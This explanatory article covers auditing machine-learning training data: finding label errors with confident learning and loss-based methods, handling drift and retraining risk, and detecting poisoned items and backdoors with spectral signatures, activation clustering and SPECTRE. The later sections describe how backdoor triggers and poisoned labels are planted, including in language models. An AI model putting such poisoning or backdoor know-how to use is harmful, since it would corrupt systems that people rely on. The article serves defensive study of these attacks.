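# Auditing training data, and the risk that frequent retraining introduces new errors

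## What is a training-data audit, and why are models retrained?

A training-data audit is a systematic inspection of a machine-learning model's training data for items that do not belong there or are mislabelled. Retraining means producing a new version of the model from newer or corrected data. Both practices address weaknesses of machine-learning models, which reproduce the faults in their training data and go out of date as the world changes after that data is collected. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends regular audits of training data and regular updates with current data. The two recommendations partly conflict, because each update brings in data that nobody has audited yet.

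### Training, testing and retraining

A training set consists of examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model should give. For instance, an email might be labeled "spam" or "not spam". During training, an algorithm measures the gap between the model's prediction and the label as a number called the loss, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. The algorithm treats every label as correct, even one that was assigned carelessly. Language models, which generate text, get most of their training without human labels. In this stage, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the words that come next, so the text itself provides the answers.

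A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some data out of training and use it only for testing. This held-out set gives a fair estimate of performance as long as its items do not also appear in the training set and it resembles the data the model is used on. Test overlap breaks the first condition, and drift, a change in the data over time, breaks the second.

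The word "retraining" covers several procedures. Training from scratch discards the old weights and starts again on a full dataset, often the old data plus the new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines fine-tuning as taking a model that has already learned general patterns and training it further on data for a particular task. Incremental updating also starts from the existing weights, but runs only a few more training steps on new data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, suggests incremental updating for tasks that change slowly. If the task changes suddenly and completely, there is little alternative, according to the chapter, to collecting new labels and training from scratch.

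The choice of procedure also matters after an audit. Deleting a faulty item from the training set does not change a model already trained on it. Training from scratch on the cleaned data removes the item's influence, while a few update steps on good data may leave it in place. NIST describes attacks designed to persist even after a developer fine-tunes the last few layers of a compromised model on clean data. A serious audit finding is therefore a reason to retrain, regardless of the model's age.

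### Kinds of contamination

Contamination is an umbrella word for faults of very different origin, and a search that finds one kind can miss another entirely.

A label error is an item whose recorded label differs from the right one. Most label errors are accidents, caused by a hurried annotator or a vague category. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a critique of research on language-model security, describes a newer source of errors, which is that developers increasingly have models write the labels. To find label errors, an auditor needs some independent evidence of what each label ought to be. A high loss on an item is an unreliable sign of an error because, as *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) explains, a model that has fitted a wrong label predicts that label with a small loss, so the item doesn't stand out from correctly labelled ones. The auditor also needs a standard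 of correctness. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as "letter" and "memo", and had to define the categories themselves because the original release contained no definitions.

A poisoned item is one that someone inserted or altered to change how the trained model behaves. Attackers have many opportunities to do this when developers gather data from websites where anyone can post anonymously. An attacker who flips a large share of the labels degrades the whole model, and NIST notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal the damage. A backdoor is much harder to notice. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a label of their choosing. The model learns to assign that label to any image that contains the patch. It still classifies images without the patch normally,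 so testing it on a held-out set that lacks the patch doesn't reveal the backdoor. In clean-label attacks, the poisoned items have plausible, unaltered labels, so a search for label errors misses them.

Auditors looking for poisoned data search for items that differ statistically from the rest or form suspicious clusters, and check where the data came from. The NSA guidance describes an attack on image collections that curators distribute as lists of web addresses. The attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures there. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, reveals the swap if the curator recorded it when compiling the list. It doesn't help if the picture was already poisoned by then.

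Test overlap occurs when a test item, or a near-copy of it, also appears in the training data, so the test partly rewards memorization. An auditor needs access to both datasets and must compare them, because the item itself may have nothing wrong with it. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies can differ in formatting, abbreviations or small errors, so finding them requires approximate matching. Larson and Leach ran this comparison separately from their review of the labels, since a correctly labeled page can still have a copy or near-copy in the test set.

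Finally, an earlier model may have shaped the data. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a lender whose model has learned that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and applicants in sneakers tend to default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. Every record in next year's data is accurate, but using the model has destroyed the pattern it relied on. According to *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020), a clinical model can likewise change the relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. An auditor cannot find this by inspecting records one by one, and needs a history of which model was in use and what people did with its output. The worst case is error amplification, in which a model's mistakes return as labels in later training data and the next version learns them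 again.

### Measuring an audit, and measuring a model

Any search for faulty items misses some and wrongly flags some sound ones. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 items, 50 of them are mislabeled, and an auditing tool flags 60.

| | Tool flags the item | Tool passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is wrong | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Label is right | 20 (false positives) | 930 (true negatives) | 950 |
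| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, is 67% (40 of 60). Recall, the share of faulty items that the tool flags, is 80% (40 of 50). The false positive rate, the share of sound items that the tool flags, is about 2.1% (20 of 950). Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that are correct, is 97%, but a tool that flags nothing would reach 95%.

Precision depends heavily on how common the fault is. If only 5 of the 1,000 items were faulty, a tool with the same recall and false positive rate would find 4 of them and raise about 21 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 16%. The problem is worse for an auditor looking for a handful of poisoned items in a large dataset, where most flagged items can be false alarms even if the false positive rate is low.

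Most tools give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. As Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* emphasises, a person chooses the threshold; it is not learned in training. Lowering it generally raises recall but also causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. In the example, it is the fraction of the 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one faulty and one sound item that the tool ranks correctly, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC cannot be calculated from the table, which records results at only one threshold.

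The same measures apply to a model in use, such as one that estimates each patient's probability of having a disease. Here "positive" means a patient with the disease, not a faulty item as in the audit. Calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, also matters for such a model. Of 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same, but doctors who relied on the new probabilities would advise against extensive surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

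The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Clinicians often use 10% for that cancer model, which Van Calster and colleagues interpret as accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. An auditor similarly weighs the labour of rechecking sound items against the harm of leaving faulty ones in.

### Drift

Suppose an email provider trains a spam filter in January. By June, spammers are advertising new products in new phrases, so the filter receives messages unlike any in its training set. The inputs have changed, but people would still label January's messages the same way. Suppose many users have also grown tired of a shop's newsletter that they used to welcome. The newsletter's text is the same as before, but its correct label has changed from "not spam" to "spam".

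P(x) is how often each kind of input x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label y given that input. Their product, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), is how often each combination of input and label occurs, so any drift must change at least one of the two factors. *CaDrift* (2026) calls a change in P(x) alone "covariate shift" and a change in P(y|x) "real concept drift", but *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, applies "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y). "Label shift" is used even less consistently. In *Dive into Deep Learning* it means a change in the overall frequency of the labels, while in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* it means a change in P(y|x).

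An operator can detect changed inputs by comparing incoming data with the training set, but this comparison may miss a change in the correct answers for those inputs. In an extreme example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog" overnight while the photographs stay the same. Only fresh labels can reveal such a change, and these are often late or expensive. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes monitoring a model at the Mayo Clinic that predicts which patients need palliative care. The team had no running record of the true outcomes, so they tracked the model's inputs and predicted probabilities instead, and had to leave out monitoring for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

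A change in how common a condition is can affect both factors at once. Faust and colleagues give the example of influenza season, when the disease becomes more common but its causes stay the same. A cough is then more likely to mean influenza than it is in summer. A model trained on summer patients may still rank patients correctly by risk during influenza season, but its probabilities will be too low, which is a failure of calibration.

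Drift also varies in pace. Data can change suddenly or gradually, old and new patterns can coexist for a while, and seasonal patterns can disappear and return. The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb that slow change suggests drift, while abrupt, dramatic change suggests that someone has tampered with the model. This is weak evidence at best, because a patient attacker can insert poisoned items slowly, and one of the guidance's own examples of drift, a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, can happen overnight.

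### Why retraining is also a risk

Staleness cost is the loss from continuing to use a model trained on older data. Google's developer course *Production ML systems* explains that training once is simpler, but the model can become outdated, while continuous training follows the data and requires more resources and monitoring. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) counts experts' time and the work of collecting and cleaning data, along with computing, as expenses of retraining. It adds that deploying a new model generally carries a higher risk.

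Part of the risk of retraining comes from the new data. NIST describes software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain it on signals recorded during normal operation because the plant's behaviour changes over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during recording, so that the retrained detector accepts them as normal and misses a later attack. Not retraining the detector would prevent this manipulation, but the detector would become less accurate as the plant changed.

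The rest of the risk comes from replacing the model. Test results and months of experience in use apply to the old version, and the new one has different weights. Even when the new data are sound, the new version may produce negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The NSA guidance therefore calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for data cleaning before every training run. A team that moves from yearly to weekly retraining does this work about fifty times a year instead of once.

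Some apparent drift does not require retraining. The Mayo Clinic team noticed that troponin tests, a type of blood test, seemed to be growing rarer among the patients their model scored. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that was not in the training data. Faust and colleagues fixed this by linking the new code to the existing input, and they advise teams to look for such upstream errors before considering retraining. A new model trained on the uncorrected records would have learned from patients whose troponin results were missing.

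## How are wrong labels found?

The most reliable way to find wrong labels is for people to recheck every item, but this is expensive. Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) present *Wake Vision*, a collection of almost six million photographs, each labelled by whether it shows a person. They paid about $7,000 to relabel roughly 70,000 photographs, and estimated that relabelling the training set would cost about $600,000. Most auditing methods therefore use a model to pick out suspicious labels for people to check. That model has usually learned from the labels being audited, which limits which errors it can find.

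### Confident learning

Confident learning compares recorded labels with a model's predicted probabilities. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out the method in *Confident Learning* and released it as a free software package, cleanlab. It works with images, text or other data, and with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

The auditor first needs predictions from a model that was not trained on the items being checked, because a model can memorise a wrong label and then predict it confidently. Cross-validation provides these predictions. The auditor splits the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to predict the labels in the fourth. Repeating this for each part gives a prediction for every item.

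Suppose six photographs of cats and dogs have gone through this process:

| Photo | Recorded label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | cat |
| B | cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | cat |
| C | cat | 0.2 | 0.8 | dog |
| D | dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog |
| E | dog | 0.3 | 0.7 | not counted |
| F | dog | 0.4 | 0.6 | not counted |

The threshold for each class is the mean predicted probability of that class among the items labelled with it. For cats this is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.633, and for dogs it is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.733. An item counts as a probable member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts only as a member of the class with the highest probability. Photo C is labelled "cat", but its dog-probability of 0.8 is above 0.733, so it counts as a probable dog. Photos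 E and F reach neither threshold and are not counted, even though "dog" is the more likely class for both.

Setting a threshold for each class is safer than taking the most likely class as the true one, because many models are overconfident about some classes. If a model gives every photo a high probability of being a cat, the threshold for counting a photo as a cat rises too. An item that resembles none of the classes will often fall below every threshold.

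The counts form a matrix:

| | Probably a cat | Probably a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cat" | 2 | 1 |
| Labelled "dog" | 0 | 1 |

This count covers only four of the six photos, so confident learning scales each row up to the number of photos with that label. The "cat" row already adds up to three, but the "dog" row adds up to one, so confident learning multiplies its entries by three. Dividing everything by six gives the joint distribution, which is the estimated share of the dataset for each combination of recorded and true label. Two sixths are cats labelled "cat", three sixths are dogs labelled "dog", and one sixth are dogs labelled "cat". The estimated error rate is one in six. Without the scaling, it would be one in four. The scaling assumes that labels left out of the count are right as often as counted labels of the same class.

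Finally, the auditor ranks the items, often by margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label. Photo C has the lowest margin, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, followed by photo F at 0.2. With an estimated one error among the six items, the auditor would check only photo C.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others. The predicted probabilities can be inaccurate, as long as they stay on the correct side of the thresholds. Suppose a photo of a dog has the label "fox", and the thresholds are 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. The method catches the error if the model gives "dog" at least 0.8 and "fox" less than 0.6. A more restrictive assumption is that the chance of each mistake depends only on the item's true class. Annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars more often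 than with bathtubs, but every photo of a leopard must be equally likely to get the label "jaguar".

The matrix can also expose faults in the categories themselves. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the categories overlap. ImageNet also has two classes for the same swimsuit, the maillot. Someone has to decide what the categories mean before rechecking photos can resolve such cases.

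### Watching the loss or the margin

Other methods look for labels that a model has trouble learning. A well-trained model has a small loss on most items, so wrong labels tend to produce unusually large losses if they are fairly rare. But a model can also memorise wrong labels, which lowers their loss, so auditors compute losses on items kept out of training or record the model's behaviour during training.

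The area under the margin uses the second approach. The auditor records the margin after each pass through the data and averages the results. The margin here is calculated from the model's raw scores, before they become probabilities. Suppose a dog labelled "cat" has margins of −3, −2, −1 and +2 after four passes. Early on, the model learns from the correctly labelled dogs, so it scores this photo as a dog too. By the fourth pass, it has memorised the wrong label. The final margin looks normal, but the average of −1 still reveals the error.

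Losses can also reveal missing labels. Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, studied pictures in which each label is a box around an object and the name of its class. An annotator may overlook an object, name it wrongly, misplace the box or draw one around empty background. Their method adds up the model's losses for the position and class of each object. If the model confidently detects a boat where the dataset has no label, the loss is high. A competing method compares class probabilities only for existing labels, so it always overlooks missing ones.

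Schubert and colleagues planted all four kinds of error in two carefully labelled datasets and tested five methods of finding them. Only their own method detected every kind efficiently. They also used it to look for real errors in several public test sets, and up to 71.5% of the 200 suggestions sampled from each set were genuine errors. On a company's private collection of car-part images, 97% were genuine. These percentages measure precision, the share of suggestions that were correct, so the method may have missed many other errors.

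### How many wrong labels do these methods find?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers checked each flagged item, or each item in a random sample for the two largest datasets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its recorded label. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, but that share varied widely between datasets. The table shows four of these datasets and two parts of Wake Vision, where Banbury and colleagues inspected the flagged labels themselves.

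| Dataset | Labels flagged | Confirmed wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |
| Wake Vision, validation set | 632 | 81 | 13% |
| Wake Vision, test set | 1,672 | 267 | 16% |

More than four in five of the labels flagged as possible errors in Wake Vision were right, even though deciding whether a photo shows a person seems easy. Banbury and colleagues concluded that they could not clean the labels without people checking them. They had three paid labellers look at every photo in the validation and test sets, and in a later check of 500 photos they judged 2.2% of the labels to be wrong.

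Measuring recall takes more work, because someone must also check the items that the tool did not flag. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine about one flagged and one unflagged image from each of its 1,000 classes. The experts judged 41% of the flagged labels wrong, but also 16% of the unflagged ones. Since confident learning had left 89% of the images unflagged, the true error rate was closer to 20% than to the 6% found earlier. By these figures, the tool had caught only about a quarter of the errors. That estimate depends on what counts as an error, because more than half of the faulty unflagged images showed two things from ImageNet's list of classes, so their recorded labels were incomplete.

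The most thorough test of recall comes from RVL-CDIP, the collection of 400,000 scanned pages that Larson and Leach audited. Seven student volunteers read every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label that they rejected or doubted. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong: 5.2% of the pages fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different category and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. These figures depend on human judgement, and on a sample of 1,500 pages the reviewers' agreement was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

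Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from eleven models and the software's default settings. The reviewers had found 11.8% of these labels wrong or doubtful, but confident learning estimated error rates of only 2.0% to 6.0%. Depending on the model, 40% to 57% of the labels it flagged were faulty, several times the rate for pages picked at random, but it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of all the faulty labels. A simpler rule, flagging every page whose label differed from the model's top prediction, found 23.5% to 38.4% of them with similar precision.

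### Why systematic errors escape

Larson and Leach point out that confident learning, the area under the margin and loss-based ranking all check labels against the predictions of a model trained on those same labels, which works only if most labels are right. Scattered, random mistakes are hard for a model to learn, so they tend to stand out. When annotators make the same mistake repeatedly, the model learns it as a pattern, so those wrong labels are harder to find.

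Suppose annotators have labeled 80 of every 100 memos with a certain layout as letters. A model trained on these labels will give such pages a "letter" probability of about 0.8. The 80 wrong labels then appear correct, with margins of about 0.6, while the 20 correct labels have margins of about −0.6 and rank as the most likely errors. Cross-validation does not help, because the same mistake occurs in every part of the dataset. The example also violates the assumption behind confident learning's guarantee, since the chance of a mistake depends on a memo's layout as well as its true class.

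RVL-CDIP's errors follow patterns of this kind. Of the 3,878 "letters" that reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos. The dataset also contains repeated copies of a placeholder that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". The placeholder belongs to none of the categories, but most copies are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set, including the 11 with other labels. An auditor relying on these predictions would therefore question only those 11 labels, although all 54 are wrong.

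A more accurate model can be worse at detecting errors. LayoutLMv3, which uses both the text and the layout of a page, was the most accurate of the eleven models used with confident learning, but it had the lowest recall of label errors, at 10.5%. On the test pages that reviewers had moved to another category, it predicted the old, wrong label 76% of the time and the corrected one only 16%. This is partly because most pages are stamped with identification codes that record where they sat in the original archive. The models had learned to use these codes to predict labels that the content of the page did not support.

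### Language models as second labellers

An auditor can compare the dataset's labels with those chosen by a model that has never trained on them. A language model can read each item and the list of categories and choose a label, and the auditor then examines the disagreements. Larson and Leach (2026) had four language models classify the text of the RVL-CDIP test pages. They did not use the models as auditors, but their results show how well this might work. The most accurate model, Llama 4 Maverick, matched 67.6% of the original labels, and 73.5% after the researchers removed the pages with faulty or doubtful labels.

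If faulty labels are as common among the pages with readable text as in the whole test set, these two figures imply that Maverick disagreed with roughly three quarters of the faulty labels and more than a quarter of the sound ones. Flagging every disagreement would give at least twice the recall that the same rule gives with the models trained on RVL-CDIP, but people would have to recheck about a third of the dataset, and only about 28% of the flagged labels would be faulty. Jev 1.13, a commercial model that chooses among given options, does slightly better when it receives the page image, with a recall of about 80% and a precision of about 34%.

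Many of the false alarms may come from the instructions, which gave the language models only the category names. A reader could not tell from a name like "budget" that cheques belong there, as they do under the written definitions that Larson and Leach later compiled. The input also matters. On a separate collection of handwritten pages, Jev recognised 22% as handwritten from the extracted text and 80% from the page image. All four language models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models with full definitions would probably raise fewer false alarms. Checking labels with a language model is less useful if a language model also wrote them, because a similar model may repeat the same mistakes.

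### The danger of deleting suspects automatically

Removing every flagged item without checking it takes almost no effort, but it can delete correctly labelled data. In the cat and dog example, it would delete photo C, a dog with the wrong label. If photo C were instead a hairless cat that the model mistook for a dog, the probabilities would be exactly the same, and the deletion would remove a rare, correctly labelled cat.

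The crowd workers who checked flagged labels for Northcutt and colleagues found many that were correct. One was for a picture of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit, looking over the nose at the runway. Another was for a picture that showed only a small part of an antique sewing machine. The model had learned mostly from more typical views of these objects.

Automatic deletion therefore tends to remove the unusual examples a model could learn most from. If the few cockpit views are deleted from the training set, the next model will be worse at recognising them, and the next audit will be more likely to flag any that remain. The original version of confident learning partly compensates for deletions by giving the remaining items more weight, which restores the size of the class but not its variety. In the example, each remaining dog would have a weight of 4/3, because the method estimates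 that there are four dogs and only three have the right label.

Deleting every flagged item from Wake Vision's test set would have removed 1,405 correctly labelled items along with 267 mislabelled ones, about 3% of the set in total. Removing so few items may barely change overall accuracy, but the damage would fall mainly on unusual cases that the model already handled badly. Deleting these cases from a test set is particularly misleading because the score goes up while the model stays the same.

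An auditor should have a person check each flagged label. The reviewer can correct the label, keep it, or remove the item if it has no right answer. Reviewers also make mistakes, and Northcutt and colleagues found rare cases in which all five workers agreed on a wrong correction.

### What happens after labels are corrected?

Correcting labels can change both a model and the test used to measure it. Larson and Leach separated the two effects by first scoring models trained on the original labels against the corrected test labels, then retraining the models on corrected data and scoring them again. They also tested the models on 1,002 newly collected pages from other sources. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models.

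| Model | Original training and test labels | Corrected test labels only | Corrected training and test labels | Pages from other sources, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | 94.8 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 83.7 → 97.2 |
| LayoutLM (text and layout) | 93.4 | 94.1 | 96.7 | 91.0 → 96.7 |
| Linear classifier (text and image) | 93.1 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 89.8 → 97.3 |
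| DiT (image) | 92.8 | 93.1 | 95.9 | 71.2 → 86.9 |
| RoBERTa (text) | 92.5 | 93.6 | 96.0 | 88.8 → 92.5 |

Correcting the test labels alone put the simple linear classifier ahead of LayoutLMv3, which had led by 1.7 points. Some of LayoutLMv3's earlier points had come from reproducing annotators' mistakes. After retraining, LayoutLMv3 regained the lead, but only by 0.4 points. Test scores rose partly because the researchers removed pages that had no clear right label, which made the test easier. The scores are also higher because some test pages have near-copies in the training data.

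The pages from other sources are better evidence that the models themselves improved, since these pages stayed the same throughout. The image models gained 10 to 16 points on them, far more than on the RVL-CDIP test set. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages, of which it recognised 16% to 31% in versions trained on the original labels and 93% in versions trained on corrected labels. Systematic label errors had therefore seriously harmed the models, but most of the harm didn't show up on the original test set because it contained the same errors.

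Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that correcting the test labels left their overall order largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the order almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at reproducing systematic label errors. The way the images were selected may also have contributed. They were flagged using the predictions of another model, ResNet-50, and workers then chose between the recorded label and the alternative ResNet-50 predicted. This favours models that resemble ResNet-50, which itself rose from 20th to second.

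Errors in training data can also reduce accuracy more in small models than in large ones. Banbury and colleagues flipped labels at random to raise the error rate of a Wake Vision training set from about 7% to 15%. The smallest model lost 1.3 points of accuracy and the largest lost 0.5. These losses are small compared with the gains from correcting RVL-CDIP. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but systematic errors probably do more harm because they all push the model in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel out during training.

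Correcting only some of the wrong labels can still improve a model. In a 2025 competition to improve Wake Vision, one participant's technique reduced the estimated error rate of the largest training set from 15.2% to 9.8%. A small model trained on the improved labels reached 87.1% accuracy, up from 82.3%, and detected 86.5% of the photographs that contained people, up from 76.7%.

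## How are poisoned items found in a labelled dataset?

Poisoned items can look normal and even have the right label, so auditors examine how a trained network processes each item. The main methods take all the items with one label and search for a minority that the network processes differently from the rest. These methods remove many known backdoors, but each relies on assumptions that an attacker can try to violate.

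### What attackers want

Attackers poison data to cause general damage, to make the model fail on particular targets, or to install a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal only general damage.

An attacker might want a spam filter to pass messages from one sender. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that need no trigger, in which the attacker changes the training labels of certain items and later submits inputs of the same kind unaltered. If one message in a test of 10,000 comes from the favoured sender, misclassifying it lowers the filter's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

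*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measures how much a backdoor affects ordinary test results, using small pictures of digits and clothing. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, yet the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer at least 96.7% of the time. An auditor can't measure that second figure, the attack success rate, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

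The poison can also be a tiny part of the data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Adding 250 mislabelled images with a trigger, about 0.5% of the total, often made the network misclassify over 90% of test images that carried the trigger. Confident learning can miss such items because the network learns to connect the trigger with the recorded label, just as it learns annotators' repeated mistakes.

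### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for the trace that a trigger leaves inside the network. A network converts an image into a series of lists of numbers. A list from one of the last layers, called the image's representation, summarises the features that matter for the final answer. A trigger that reliably predicts the label helps a classifier, so training tends to amplify it in the representation. The same search failed on the raw pixels because ordinary differences between photographs obscured the trigger.

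The auditor first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, the auditor then averages the representations, subtracts this average from each one, and finds the direction in which the results vary most. Each item's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the representation of item i, R̄ is the class average and v is the unit vector in the direction of greatest variance. The auditor removes the items with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned items the auditor expects, to allow for some sound items with high scores.

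Suppose six photographs have the label "bird", and E and F are really aeroplanes with a trigger. Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation:

| Photo | Representation | After subtracting the average (4, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bird) | (1, 1) | (−3, −1) | 9 |
| B (bird) | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | 9 |
| C (bird) | (3, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
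| D (bird) | (3, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| E (poisoned) | (8, 1) | (4, −1) | 16 |
| F (poisoned) | (8, 3) | (4, 1) | 16 |

The first number varies much more than the second, so v is (1, 0) and the score is the square of the first number in the third column. An auditor who expects two poisoned photos removes three: E, F, and either A or B.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the poisoned and sound items are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold catches more than a 1 − ε share of the poisoned items and flags less than an ε share of the sound ones. In the example, ε is 1/3 and σ² is 1, so the squared distance must be at least 18, and it is 36. The required distance between the averages grows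 as the poison becomes rarer, from about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned to about 24.5σ when 1% is.

In the main experiments, the poison made up 5% or 10% of the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the network to predict. The attacks succeeded on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images. After removal and retraining, the success rate fell to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method left the most poison behind, 57 of 250 images, in the attack that the network had learned least well. It still worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a more varied class of "pets".

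These results give little information about false alarms. The auditor doesn't know which class is the target, so the published procedure removes items from all of them. With 500 poisoned images in one CIFAR-10 class, it would delete 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at most 6.7% of the deleted images could be poisoned. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2018) objected that the researchers had not tested whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm.

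### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for two separate groups within a class. In one example, the training data for a traffic sign classifier includes pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled "speed limit". The network classifies both these pictures and real speed limit signs as "speed limit", but it recognises the real signs by their usual features and the poisoned pictures by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker.

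For each item, the auditor records the activations in the network's last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes just before its answer, and compresses them to about ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters. It does this even when the data is clean, so the auditor still has to check whether one of the clusters contains the poisoned items.

The check that takes the least work compares the sizes of the two clusters within a class. In the experiments, clean classes usually split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. This check assumes that the attacker controls less than half of the class and that the auditor has some idea how much. Another check, the silhouette score, measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11, so the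 ranges overlap slightly.

The most reliable check also required the most computation. The auditor trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the items left out. Sound items mostly get their recorded label, while the stop signs with stickers should be classified as stop signs. Chen and colleagues divide the number of items that get their recorded label by the number that get the most common other label. A result below 1 indicates poison. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54.

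With 10% of each class poisoned, the method separated clean from poisoned digits with 99.97% accuracy, against 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs and film reviews. The researchers could not install a backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier with 10% poison or less, so they tested detection there only at higher poison rates. Poisoned items with subtle triggers are also harder to separate from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 images, which leaves poisoned and clean representations mixed together.

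### Correcting for ordinary variation with SPECTRE

The spectral method checks the direction of greatest variance, but the difference between sound and poisoned items may lie in another direction. Suppose the second number in the third column of the six-photo example were five times larger, perhaps because it reflects the brightness of the sky. The direction of greatest variance would then be (0, 1), and every photo would score 25. The poisoned photos would be as far from the birds as before, but the method would no longer detect them.

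*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by whitening, which rescales the representations so that sound items vary equally in every direction. In the example, the second number would shrink by a factor of five, restoring the original scores. But the auditor doesn't know which items are sound, and whitening all six photos together would equalise the variance of the whole group, poison included, leaving no direction of greatest variance to find. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a mathematical argument that filtering can fail for this reason. SPECTRE therefore calculates the average and spread with a robust estimator, which limits how much a small group of outliers can affect them.

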